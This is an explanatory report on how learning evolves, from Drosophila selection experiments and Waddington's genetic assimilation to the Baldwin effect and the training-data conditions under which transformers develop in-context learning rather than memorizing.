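The selected flies also aged faster. Females' lives were 15 percent shorter than those of the controls and males' were 10 percent shorter, although wild flies rarely live long enough for this to matter much. Kawecki describes evidence that both trade-offs also work in reverse. Populations that evolved slower aging learned poorly, and so did populations that evolved to grow on very poor food. But the selected flies developed as quickly as the controls, grew as large and laid as many eggs when young.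 Separate experiments also found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasitoids, insects whose young feed on fly larvae.

The other cost arises when flies use their ability to learn. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) took five selected and five control populations after 57 generations and caged two groups of 100 flies from each population. For 24 days, one group learned from quinine in the dishes to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next, while the other group had the same dishes without quinine. All the flies had little to eat overnight, because the researchers expected trade-offs to appear more readily under stress.

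From about day 12, the selected flies that had to keep learning laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with flies from the same populations that had nothing to learn. The same training did not have this effect on the control populations, which showed no detectable learning from it, so the quinine or the general stress of the treatment probably did not cause the decline. Survival was about 70 percent in all groups.

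The populations varied a lot around this average, though. Only two of the five selected populations showed a clear decline when Mery and Kawecki analyzed them one by one. Over the last six days, egg laying had suffered most in the populations that still learned best, with a correlation of −0.93. That estimate is imprecise because there were only five populations, but none of them kept up both good learning and high egg production to the end.

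Mery and Kawecki considered two main explanations. Learning may use up energy and protein that would otherwise go into eggs, or the flies may have accumulated conflicting memories until they treated both fruits as bad and held back their eggs. But conflicting memories should have reduced learning and egg laying together, whereas the populations that kept one tended to lose the other. If each new round of learning reduces egg laying, very frequent change within a lifetime makes learning less advantageous, both because old experience becomes less reliable and because keeping up requires more rounds of learning.

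### Small populations, artificial cues and wild flies

In 2009, Dunlap and Stephens wrote that there were "few hard facts about how learning evolves," and ten years later Dunlap and colleagues still described the experimental literature as small. It has grown slowly since. Dunlap's laboratory, Cognition on the Wing, lost its evolved populations when the pandemic forced it to close, and has been analyzing the remaining data while planning new experiments.

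The main experiments all use fruit flies, mostly in populations small enough for chance to affect which genes survive. Testing more flies from the same population does little to solve this problem, because they share the same history of selection and luck. The number of separate populations matters more, and the most detailed comparisons by Mery and Kawecki used five of each kind. The cues are also much simpler than those in nature. When a cage holds two dishes and one is soaked in quinine, a fly can hardly avoid the relevant experience.

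It is also unclear how much wild flies depend on learning, since they live short lives and have no nest to return to. Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013), in *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, gave flies orange and apple food, one of which was bitter, and then released them into a large greenhouse full of potted plants. Flies that had found orange bitter were more likely to end up in apple-scented traps than flies that had found apple bitter. The effect lasted through a night in the greenhouse without either smell, and it also appeared when the flies learned in the greenhouse.

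The greenhouse had no other obvious food, however, and earlier releases in the field gave mixed results. Some learning disappears outside a small container. A male confined with an unreceptive female stops courting other females for several hours, but this doesn't happen when the flies have more room. Zrelec and colleagues also suggest that flies may have kept some ability to learn only as a by-product of the flexibility that a nervous system needs to develop. If so, wild flies' ability to learn would be poor evidence that their environment had favored learning.

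## How a learned response becomes innate

A fly that learns to avoid pineapple doesn't pass on what it learned, so its offspring have to learn it again. But if the same response remains useful for many generations, selection can produce animals that respond that way without learning to. This is an example of genetic assimilation, in which a trait that first developed only in response to a cue evolves to develop without it. Ordinary selection can produce this result, although it looks like the inheritance of acquired traits that Lamarck proposed in 1809. The biologist Conrad Waddington named the process and demonstrated it with a trait of the fruit fly's wing that involves no learning.

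### Waddington's crossveinless flies

A short vein called the posterior crossvein links two of the long veins in a fruit fly's wing. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) heated pupae from a wild Edinburgh strain to 40°C for four hours, roughly a day after they had formed. Some of the adults that emerged had a gap in this vein or lacked it. No fly of the strain had this "crossveinless" trait without the heat shock. In most generations Waddington heated about 2,000 pupae and bred only from the crossveinless adults. In a second line, he bred only from heated flies with normal wings.

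In the first line, the share of heated flies with the trait rose from 34 percent at the start to 62 percent in generation 5, partly because Waddington had by then found the age at which flies were most sensitive to the heat shock. It reached 85 percent in generation 16. In the second line, the share had fallen to 7 percent by generation 16, but it later rose again for reasons he could not explain.

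Waddington also raised some pupae from the first line without heat in every generation. All developed normal wings until generation 14, when a few crossveinless flies appeared. By generation 16, 1 to 2 percent of the unheated flies were crossveinless. He bred from these, and further selection produced four lines in which 67 to 95 percent of flies were crossveinless at an ordinary 25°C. At 18°C nearly all were, so the trait no longer depended on heat.

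The standard explanation is that the necessary genetic variants were already present in the Edinburgh strain but had no visible effect. In the model from *Evolution of genetic assimilation*, a fly becomes crossveinless if it produces more than a threshold amount of some substance. At normal temperatures the threshold is so high that no fly exceeds it. Heat lowers the threshold, so the flies that naturally produce the most show the trait. Breeding from them combines variants that were scattered across the population, and the average amount rises until some flies exceed even the normal threshold.

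Waddington's numbers fit this model reasonably well. If the amounts follow a bell curve whose spread stays the same, the figures for generation 16 imply that one unheated fly in several thousand would have been crossveinless in the original strain, which is rare enough to miss easily.

Waddington considered whether the heat might have caused new mutations instead. His crosses showed that many genes contributed to the trait, and he argued that so many new mutations could not have arisen and spread in so few generations. He had also picked the trait arbitrarily, so there was no reason to think that a missing vein helps a fly survive heat. However, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated the experiment using modern sequencing and found that new mutations can also drive assimilation, according to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes.

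### A needle in a haystack

Learning can expose genetic differences to selection in a similar way. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others proposed that what animals learn could affect evolution without altering the genes they pass on. Researchers use the term "Baldwin effect" for several versions of this idea. In this report, it means that learning speeds up the evolution of an innate response.

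Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated the effect with a deliberately extreme simulation. Each of 1,000 animals has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, and one gene for each. A gene can make its connection present, make it absent or leave it undecided. Only one of the 2<sup>20</sup> possible networks, a little over a million, is of any use. During its life, an animal gets up to 1,000 trials, and in each it sets its undecided connections at random. If it hits on the good network, it recognizes this and keeps the settings. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness,

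$$W = 1 + \frac{19\,n}{1000},$$

where *n* is the number of trials it has left when it succeeds, or 0 if it never does. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, in which undecided genes are still undecided.

Without learning, an animal with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none, so selection can't favor partial progress. Even if an animal had all 20, its offspring would probably lose the combination if it mated with an ordinary animal. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated populations never solved the problem without learning.

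With learning, partial progress counts. An animal with *q* undecided genes, and the right version of all the others, succeeds on any one trial with probability 2<sup>−*q*</sup>. Its average fitness is

$$\overline{W}(q) = 20 - \frac{19}{1000} \times \frac{1-(1-2^{-q})^{1000}}{2^{-q}},$$

where the last fraction is the average number of trials it uses. The formula gives these values:

| Undecided genes, if all the others are right | Chance of success per trial | Average fitness |
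|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 19.9 |
| 0 | Certain | 20.0 |

An animal with even one wrong gene can never succeed, so its fitness is 1. But selection can now climb a slope around the good network. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

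At the start, half of the genes are undecided, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong, so only about three animals in 1,000 have no wrong gene. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, repeated the simulation and found about two successful animals per generation at first. Most of their offspring failed because they inherited wrong genes from the other parent. Progress became rapid once successful animals began to mate with each other. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, reports that the wrong genes disappear by about generation 20. By then the simulation has produced about 20,000 animals, far fewer than the roughly one million possible networks.

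Many genes remain undecided, though. Houghton reports that about 45 percent are undecided after generation 20, and in Belew's replication about 30 percent were still undecided after 500 generations. Hinton and Nowlan explain that an animal with only a few undecided genes learns the right settings almost at once. Replacing one of six undecided genes with the right one raises fitness by about 3 percent, while replacing the last two raises it by only 0.3 percent.

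This can't fully explain a share of 45 percent, or nine genes out of 20, because replacing one of nine undecided genes would still raise fitness by about 30 percent. Another likely reason is that the original simulation had no mutation. Belew points out that without mutation, a population can't recover a version of a gene that it has lost by chance, so if every animal carries the undecided version at some position, the right one can't return.

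The simulation also gives little evidence of how often learning speeds up evolution in nature. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that the effect is of little interest if partial solutions are already useful without learning. Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, similarly criticizes models that show the speed-up for assuming that one type is far better than the rest and that all the others are equally bad.

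### When learning shields poor genes

Learning can also slow genetic change by letting animals with poor innate behavior catch up, which modelers call the hiding effect. A 1994 model by Papaj describes insects adapting to a new host plant. An insect's innate response runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and learning moves its behavior toward 1 over its life. Under the formulas in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2009), an insect that starts at 0.6 has a fitness of 0.84 without learning, compared with 0.36 for one that starts at 0.2. With 100 learning trials at a fairly high learning rate (0.06), their fitnesses are 0.996 and 0.982. The advantage of the better genes shrinks from 133 percent to 1.4 percent, so selection barely favors them.

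Paenke and colleagues worked out when each effect occurs. Let *f*(*x*) be the fitness of an animal with genetic value *x* if it can't learn, and *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) its fitness if it can. The proportional gain from learning is

$$g(x) = \frac{f_L(x)}{f(x)}.$$

When fitness rises with *x*, learning speeds up the evolution of the innate response if *g* also rises with *x*, slows it down if *g* falls, and has no effect on its speed if *g* is constant. The proof requires that fitness and *g* each change in only one direction across the range of genes in the population, and it covers the change over one generation.

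Selection depends on relative fitness, so learning strengthens it only by increasing the fitter animal's offspring by a larger proportion. Suppose two animals would leave one and two offspring without learning. If learning adds one offspring to each, they leave two and three, and the second animal's advantage falls from 100 to 50 percent. If they instead leave 1.2 and 4 with learning, its advantage grows. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning barely helps an animal with 15 undecided genes but greatly helps one with eight. In Papaj's model, the animals with the worst genes gain the most.

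Both effects can occur in the same population at different times. In one of Paenke and colleagues' simulations, learning sped up evolution for roughly the first 160 generations and then slowed it. Morgan (2020) reports a similar pattern in theoretical work, where plasticity can make a useful trait appear sooner but delay its genetic fixation, because animals that reliably acquire the trait gain little from further genetic change. *How adaptive learning affects evolution* (Sznajder, Sabelis and Egas, 2012) traces conflicting results to differences in how models represent learning and fitness, and in the time scale used to measure evolution.

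### Selection for one fruit

In Mery and Kawecki's first selection experiment, flies had to switch between orange and pineapple every generation. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004), some populations always had to lay their eggs on orange and others always on pineapple. For each fruit, half of the populations could first learn to avoid the other fruit, which contained bitter quinine for three hours. The rest never encountered quinine, so only an innate preference could help them. Each of the four treatments began with eight populations.

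After 23 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured innate preference by letting flies choose without any quinine. Paenke and colleagues give the average percentages:

| Right fruit | Eggs on that fruit at the start | Generation 23, without a chance to learn | Generation 23, with a chance to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

The chance to learn sped up the evolution of a preference for pineapple but slowed the evolution of a preference for orange. Kawecki describes this as the first direct evidence that learning can do either. The insecticide accident that disrupted the first experiment also left fewer populations in this one for a second test in generation 46, but both differences persisted. The difference for orange was still statistically clear, while the difference for pineapple was clear only when Mery and Kawecki combined the two three-hour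 test periods. Even so, all four surviving populations that could learn had a stronger innate preference for pineapple than any that could not.

The starting preferences may explain the contrast. Paenke and colleagues suggest that learning helps most when a fly's innate preference is intermediate. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the right one, while a fly that strongly prefers the right fruit has little to gain from learning. The gain from learning would therefore rise as a population moved from 42 percent toward 50, but fall in one that started at 58 percent. A simulation based on this idea reproduced the directions of both effects. But Paenke and colleagues had chosen a gain that peaks at 50 percent, so the simulation shows only that the explanation could work.

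One result is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on learning. By the last three hours of the test, the period whose eggs counted toward selection, the flies selected for pineapple showed no detectable effect of training to avoid orange, even though their ancestors had received this training in every generation. Mery and Kawecki suggest that only a small minority may have responded, or that the response may have been stronger earlier in the experiment. They also consider the flies' tendency to lay eggs where others have laid theirs. A rare fly that preferred pineapple might therefore follow the majority to orange, but if learning moved the majority to pineapple, her preference would have more effect. They did not test these possibilities.

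### Why learning gives way to instinct

An innate response can replace a learned one only if animals that need less learning leave more offspring. They usually do so because learners perform badly at first. Mery cites bumblebees, which need practice before they can handle an unfamiliar flower efficiently, and young birds that die from inexperience at finding food. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* points out that an animal that is slow to learn to walk may also die early, so selection favors genes that speed up this learning. Over many generations, the behavior may become easier to learn before it becomes innate.

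In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the disadvantage of learning is the time an animal spends without the good network. If success on the last trial raised fitness as much as success on the first, an animal with six undecided genes would be as fit as one with none, because it almost never fails in 1,000 trials. Selection would then not favor replacing those genes.

When animals learn slowly, their innate differences also remain visible for longer. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, considered animals that reproduce throughout life and whose learning curves all have the same shape. The longer learning took to bring benefits, the less it sped up or slowed evolution, because the animals spent more of their lives relying on innate behavior. Transformers raise a similar question, because their in-context learning can fade during long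 training.

Instinct should not replace learning if the best response keeps changing between generations, as it did in Mery and Kawecki's first experiment. Even when one response is always best, the population needs genetic variants that can produce it without experience. The innate preferences in the 2004 experiment showed no consistent change after generation 31 and remained well short of 100 percent. Mery and Kawecki suggest that a complete innate preference may be difficult or impossible for the flies to evolve. If so, the ability to learn could remain useful indefinitely, even though the right fruit never changes.

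## Training data that produces in-context learning

In the experiments of Chan and colleagues, each handwritten character kept the same label throughout training. Many of the networks still learned to take labels from the context, and they could do this for characters that were not in the training data. This does not fit the simple rule for animals, by which fixed labels should favor memorizing, just as a fruit that is the right choice in every generation should favor an innate preference.

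Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer networks, changing one property of the training data at a time, and scored the networks on the ICL and IWL probes. One such property was the share of bursty sequences, in which the query's class appears three times in the context.

### More bursts and more classes

With 1,600 classes and no bursty sequences, eight randomly chosen context images include the query's class in only about one sequence in 200, so the context is almost useless. As Chan and colleagues raised the share of bursty sequences, ICL rose and IWL fell. They used a share of 90 percent in most of the later experiments. The networks that used ICL at that share had not found the best solution, because relying on context works only for the bursty sequences and memorizing every label would have let them answer all of them.

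With the share fixed, more classes also produced more ICL and less IWL. Going from 100 to 1,600 classes makes each class 16 times rarer, but that doesn't fully explain the drop in memorizing, because the network with 1,600 classes had memorized less even after the same number of appearances per class. To go beyond Omniglot's 1,623 characters, Chan and colleagues rotated the images by quarter turns and mirrored them, which gave 12,800 classes. ICL rose and IWL fell again. Part of this last change may be due to symmetrical characters. A circle looks the same after a quarter turn, so identical shapes had different labels.

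Neither property was enough alone. The networks developed ICL only when the data had both bursty sequences and a large number of classes.

### Several labels and varied handwriting

A word can have several meanings, but it usually keeps one of them throughout a document. Chan and colleagues imitated this by giving each class several possible labels. For each sequence, they picked one of a class's labels at random and used it every time the class appeared. The more labels a class had, the stronger in-context learning became. The test of in-weights learning is less informative here, because a class with several labels has no single correct label for the model to store.

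In another experiment, the researchers varied how much the images within a class differed. Each class had a single drawing in the easiest version, that drawing with random noise added in the intermediate versions, and drawings by all 20 people in the hardest. More variation reduced in-weights learning and, to their surprise, increased in-context learning. Varied handwriting makes it harder to match the query to an example in the context, but it evidently made memorizing the classes even harder. With all 20 drawings, characters were hard to recognize at all, which limited both scores.

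### Common classes in the weights, rare ones from the context

In these experiments every class was equally common, and no network kept both abilities. Large language models have both, and the words they train on are far from equally common. Chan and colleagues therefore tried a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank *k* appears with probability

$$p(k) = \frac{k^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{12800} j^{-\alpha}}.$$

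The exponent *α* sets how uneven the distribution is. At 0, all 12,800 classes are equally common.

At an exponent of 1, the sum in the denominator is about 10.03, so the most common class makes up 10 percent of appearances. The numerators for the ten most common classes, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, add up to 2.93, so those classes make up 29 percent. Under a uniform distribution, each class would have a share of 1/12,800. The Zipfian share, 1/(10.03*k*), is smaller than that for every class beyond about rank 1,276. Nine-tenths of the classes are therefore rarer than they would be under a uniform distribution, the last one by a factor of ten, but together they still make up 23 percent of appearances.

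| Exponent | Share of the 10 most common classes | Share of the classes beyond rank 1,276 | ICL | IWL of the 10 most common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 90% | High | None |
| 1 | 29% | 23% | High | High |
| 3 | 99.6% | Less than 0.0001% | Lost | Reduced |

At an exponent of 1, the networks memorized the common classes and could also learn new ones from context. At an exponent of 3, the three most common classes make up 97 percent of appearances. Rare classes then hardly affect the loss, and the networks get little practice even on most of the ten most common classes.

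The networks did not memorize the rare classes at any exponent. Chan and colleagues counted every class outside the top ten as rare, and accuracy on this group stayed at chance. If each class counts equally, memorizing the few dozen most common of these 12,790 classes would barely raise the average, so the result mainly concerns the long tail.

The combination at an exponent of 1 is also weaker than it appears from the main scores, because the networks had both abilities but did not reliably use the right one. When Chan and colleagues allowed any label as an answer, not only the two in the context, these networks still did significantly better than chance, but their ICL scores were relatively low because they often gave a label that was not in the context. The probe also used the labels of the two most common classes, 0 and 1, so the networks had to override the associations they had learned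 most strongly.

Word frequencies in many languages follow a power law with an exponent of about 1. This matches the best value Chan and colleagues found, but they call the match a coincidence and note that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

### A race between two solutions

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the effects of burstiness, the number of classes, variation within a class and the Zipfian distribution in a much smaller network with two attention layers and a classifier. The items were random points scattered around a center for each class. Reddy suggests that such a network learns to infer labels from context and to memorize them in its weights, independently and at different speeds, until its loss is close to zero. Little error then remains to correct, so the method it learned faster remains stronger.

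This would explain the Zipfian result. The network soon memorizes the common classes because they appear often. The rare classes still cause errors, which push the network toward ICL. Once it can label them correctly from the context, the loss is close to zero and memorizing stops. At a Zipf exponent of 1, Reddy's network did not memorize the less frequent classes either.

Reddy's network always ended up memorizing when some of the sequences were not bursty, but 10 percent of such sequences did not prevent ICL in the experiments of Chan and colleagues. The difference may partly reflect how far training had progressed, since some of Chan and colleagues' networks also moved from ICL toward IWL as training continued. When Reddy mixed in sequences of new classes with random labels, which only ICL could solve, his network learned both methods. This showed that the tradeoff does not come from a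 lack of capacity in the network.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* puts part of this race into a formula. In its simplified transformers, memorizing common pairs comes first. Once it is complete, and if the vocabulary is large, the gradient that builds ICL shrinks to a fraction

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. Here *f*<sub>r</sub> is the share of queries about rare tokens, and *f*<sub>v</sub> is how often a common token has an answer other than its usual one. If 10 percent of queries involve rare tokens and common tokens always keep their usual answers, the fraction is 0.10. If the answer also differs for 20 percent of common queries, it rises to 0.28. If there are no rare tokens and no changed answers, the gradient disappears.

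Burstiness has the opposite effect, because the gradient toward ICL is about *b* times as large when the relevant pair appears *b* times in the context. The proof assumes that the context is much longer than *b*. In the Omniglot experiments, the query's class fills three of eight places, so the exact factor may not apply to them.

The four properties therefore favor ICL in different ways:

| More of this property | Does the right label change between sequences? | Effect on memorizing | Effect on using the context |
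|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty sequences | No | Fewer queries that only memory can answer | The context contains the answer more often |
| Classes | No | More to store, with less practice on each | No direct benefit |
| Labels per class | Yes | Any single stored label is often wrong | The context shows which label applies |
| Variation within a class | No | More forms to recognize | Matching becomes harder too |

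Only the number of labels puts a permanent limit on memorizing. If a class has four equally likely labels, a network that ignores the context is right at most a quarter of the time, however long it trains. More classes and more varied handwriting slow memorizing down, but the right label stays the same, so a network could still store it eventually. (The theory's rare tokens are an extreme case, because none of them ever appears twice.)

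In the biological terms, several labels per class lower fixity, while the other three properties leave it perfect. Those three more closely resemble the conditions in Dridi and Lehmann's model, where learning evolved because there were too many stimuli to store a response to each and the same stimuli recurred close together. However, the animals in that model had a fixed number of slots for storing responses. The transformers memorized more when fewer sequences were bursty, so in the other cases they were limited at least partly by a lack of time or incentive to memorize, rather than a lack of capacity.

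### Repetition within a context

A transformer can solve the ICL task with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier match to the current item and copies what followed it. Reddy describes a version with two layers. In the first layer, each label's position takes in information about the image just before it. In the second, the query attends to the position whose stored image resembles it and copies the label from that position. Neither step is useful without the other, so the model improves slowly at first and then suddenly.

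Repetition shortens the wait. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analyzed a simple network that must learn which of *T* items matters. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant item gets only 1/*T* of it and has little effect on the output. If that item appears *B* times, it gets *B*/*T*. The time before the loss drops sharply is roughly proportional to

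$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{B},$$

where *d* is the number of values that describe each item.

They then trained transformers to recall which token had followed a query token earlier in the context, and tested them on sequences without repetition. Repeating the query token within the context made in-context learning appear up to four times sooner. Making two tokens more common across the training set made it appear up to twice as soon. But with too much repetition, the networks could succeed in training by copying the most frequent answer, which didn't work on the test.

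In this recall task, a longer context and a larger vocabulary both delayed ICL. By the formula that Zucchet and colleagues fitted, ICL takes almost five times as long to emerge when the number of pairs in the context doubles, and 1.7 times as long when the vocabulary doubles. The answer could only come from the context, so memorizing could not compete with ICL. In the Omniglot experiments, a large number of classes probably favored ICL only because it slowed memorizing more than it slowed ICL. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads, and suggests that burstiness helps by bringing items of the same class closer together, as if the context were shorter.

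The query's class does not have to appear three times in the context. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) repeated the Omniglot task but placed exact copies of the query image in the context instead of other people's drawings of the same character. ICL became stronger and faded less during training, and a single copy was enough to produce it. They conclude that burstiness is not essential. In the broader sense of the word, though, a context that contains the query's class even once is still bursty, because a random context would almost never contain it.

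Exact copies make it trivial to match the query to an example, so the network can learn the rest of the induction head first. This is compatible with the earlier finding that ICL was weaker when each class had only one drawing, because in that experiment the drawing was the same in every sequence, which also made memorizing easy. Bratulić and colleagues kept the variety across sequences and removed it only between the query and its copies. Together, the results suggest that ICL does best when items vary a lot across training but are easy to match within a context.

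This distinction matters more for images that are harder to recognize than handwritten characters. On three collections of photographs and textures, burstiness alone produced no ICL, while exact copies produced strong ICL and left IWL largely unaffected. Bratulić and colleagues also trained networks on recordings of the brain's electrical activity and tested them on three unfamiliar datasets, where chance accuracy was 33 percent. With burstiness alone, the networks scored 33 to 34 percent. Adding exact copies and sometimes swapping labels during training produced a clear but modest improvement, to 38, 40 and 48 percent.

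Label swapping also led to ICL on Omniglot. With only 200 classes, bursty sequences did not produce ICL until Bratulić and colleagues gave the query's class a random wrong label in 20 percent of sequences, using the same wrong label wherever that class appeared in the context. They interpret this as evidence that ICL develops when memorizing is difficult. But swapping, like giving each class several labels, also sometimes makes the memorized label wrong while the context still shows the label the model must predict.

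The context in these bursty sequences is always reliable, because a class that returns keeps the same label. Varying the share of bursty sequences therefore changes only how often the context is useful. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied small language models, separately varying how often a word pair recurred in the context and how reliably the first word predicted the second. Both strongly affected whether induction heads formed, and together they largely separated the cases where the heads formed from those where they didn't.

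Researchers have also started to choose contexts deliberately. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, further trained existing language models on tasks such as translation, with worked examples in the context. Models given random examples gradually lost the ability to use a relevant one. Those given only examples that resembled the target stored less of the task in their weights and sometimes copied from the context regardless of relevance. Mixing the two kinds of examples preserved both the ability to use the context and the ability to store the task in the weights. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that practice at copying improved retrieval from the context, but made networks worse at modeling language when it replaced ordinary training. The researchers therefore mixed repeated sentences into normal text.

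### Networks without attention

Chan and colleagues also concluded that ICL requires the right kind of network as well as the right data. They trained two types of recurrent network, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a running summary. These networks must compress the context before the query arrives, whereas a transformer can look back at every example. They tried 15 combinations of training settings for each type at two depths. None of the 60 runs produced ICL, and the recurrent networks were no better than transformers at memorizing.

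Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the task with 13 kinds of network in 1,512 training runs. No network developed ICL without bursty sequences. When at least 90 percent of sequences were bursty, all three types of recurrent network developed it in their best runs, and one type did so at 50 percent. On average the recurrent networks still failed, and Lee and colleagues credit the successes to lucky training settings. The 2022 result therefore shows that recurrent networks usually fail to develop ICL on this task, not that they are unable to.

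A network's ability to use the context can also differ from its tendency to do so. RetNet, a newer alternative to the transformer, was among the best in several tasks that could be solved only from the context. When it could memorize instead, it developed ICL in only 2 of 108 runs. When half of the sequences were bursty, a transformer based on the design of Llama 2 strongly favored ICL, but a similar one based on GPT-2 did not. Lee and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from how each design represents an item's position.

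Recurrent networks can also do well on some tasks without special luck. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), a recurrent network predicted the next item in a small artificial language about as well as a transformer, even though it can't form induction heads. *Learning without training* (2025) offers a possible reason why recurrent networks usually do worse. It treats each added example as a small temporary change to the network's weights. With attention, these changes shrink steadily as the context grows, but in a recurrent network they remain unstable.

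In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) tested multilayer perceptrons, which have neither attention nor recurrence. These simple networks take in the whole sequence at once and pass it through layers with fixed connections. On a version of Reddy's task, they did about as well as transformers given the same amount of computation. Like transformers, the perceptrons changed from memorizing to ICL as the number of classes grew, although they needed somewhat more classes. *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* (2026) reports ICL in simulated chemical reactions, tested on classes that never appeared in training.

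The effect of the data is therefore not limited to transformers, but attention can still help. In another of Tong and Pehlevan's tasks, the network had to infer a numerical relationship from examples. Plain perceptrons failed once the context held more than 26 examples, while transformers generally stayed close to the best possible accuracy.

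## Why more varied data tips a network from memorizing to using context

The more classes Stephanie Chan and colleagues included in the training data, the more their networks relied on in-context learning (ICL). Other researchers varied task diversity, the number of different tasks or item-label pairs in the training data, over a much wider range. They found a fairly sharp threshold above which networks can solve tasks that never appeared in training. This is puzzling because memorizing the training tasks would often give a lower training loss.

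One explanation is that the network runs out of room to memorize. Another is that memorization and in-context learning compete, and in-context learning wins if it develops before the network has finished memorizing. A third is that training favors a simple solution until a more complex one reduces the loss enough to make up for its complexity.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The network receives up to 16 examples from one task, each with a list of eight random inputs, **x**, and a result

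$$y = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \text{noise}.$$

The network has to predict each result from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew *M* tasks at random, trained networks only on these tasks, and tested them on both the same tasks and new ones.

They could calculate the best possible predictions under two assumptions. If only the *M* training tasks can occur, the best method weighs each of them by how well it fits the examples so far. Task *i* gets a weight proportional to

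$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)^2\right),$$

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise, and the estimate of **w** is the weighted average. If any task can occur, the best method is ridge regression, a standard technique that estimates **w** from the examples alone.

The first method stores the tasks in the weights but still needs the context to identify the current one, so it resembles the water flea's inherited rule for growing a helmet. Researchers still call it memorizing because it fails on tasks outside the stored set.

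With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched the memorizing method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved toward ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Longer training brought the networks' predictions closer to the memorizing method's below that threshold and closer to ridge regression's above it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar split in a simplified model. The model's training loss always fell, but its loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100.

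When Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of **w** to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time. The number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with that length, so the networks above the threshold had not simply seen nearly every possible task.

Fixity can't explain the threshold either. If training picks a task at random for each sequence, the task changes from one sequence to the next 98 percent of the time with 64 tasks and more than 99.9 percent with 32,768, so fixity is very low in both cases. The main difference is how many tasks a memorizing network has to store.

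Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar transition in classification. They turned MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into many tasks by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the ten labels differently for each task. The network received up to 100 labeled images from one task. When trained on few tasks, it labeled images from those tasks correctly right away, and further examples didn't help. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given. With at least 8,192 tasks, it could also learn new ones, including tasks made from pictures of clothing.

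### Running out of room

A network's weights can store only a limited amount. When Kirsch and colleagues trained simple networks that saw one image and no examples, the number of tasks these networks could fit grew in proportion to their size. Limited capacity may also have mattered in the transformers they trained. Near 6,000 tasks, the runs that learned a general method reached a lower training loss than the runs that memorized, as one would expect if memorizing had become too hard for a network of that size.

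Some results from regression support this. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. But widening the larger network had no effect. Raventós and colleagues also considered whether a network might do well on new tasks because its memory of so many training tasks is blurred. They calculated how well the memorizing method would do with the most favorable amount of blur, and the transformers still did better on new tasks.

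### A race between memorizing and matching

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) turns Reddy's earlier idea of a race between memorization and in-context learning into a theory that predicts the threshold.

The experiment used *K* items, each a random list of 63 numbers with a permanent label, +1 or −1. Each context contained *N* = 100 of these items with their labels, and the target was a copy of one of them. Every training sequence could therefore be solved either by remembering the target's label or by reading it from the context. The network had one attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron. When *K* was far below 10,000, it memorized the labels and didn't develop in-context learning (ICL), and when *K* was far above 10,000, it developed ICL and didn't memorize the labels.

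To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model with two separate parts, whose outputs add up to the answer. The perceptron sees only the target, so all it can do is memorize. The attention part compares the target with the items in the context and copies their labels. Two adjustable numbers control it: *β* sets how sharply attention concentrates on a matching item, and *w* sets how strongly the copied label affects the answer. If one item matches, its share of the attention is

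$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N - 1}.$$

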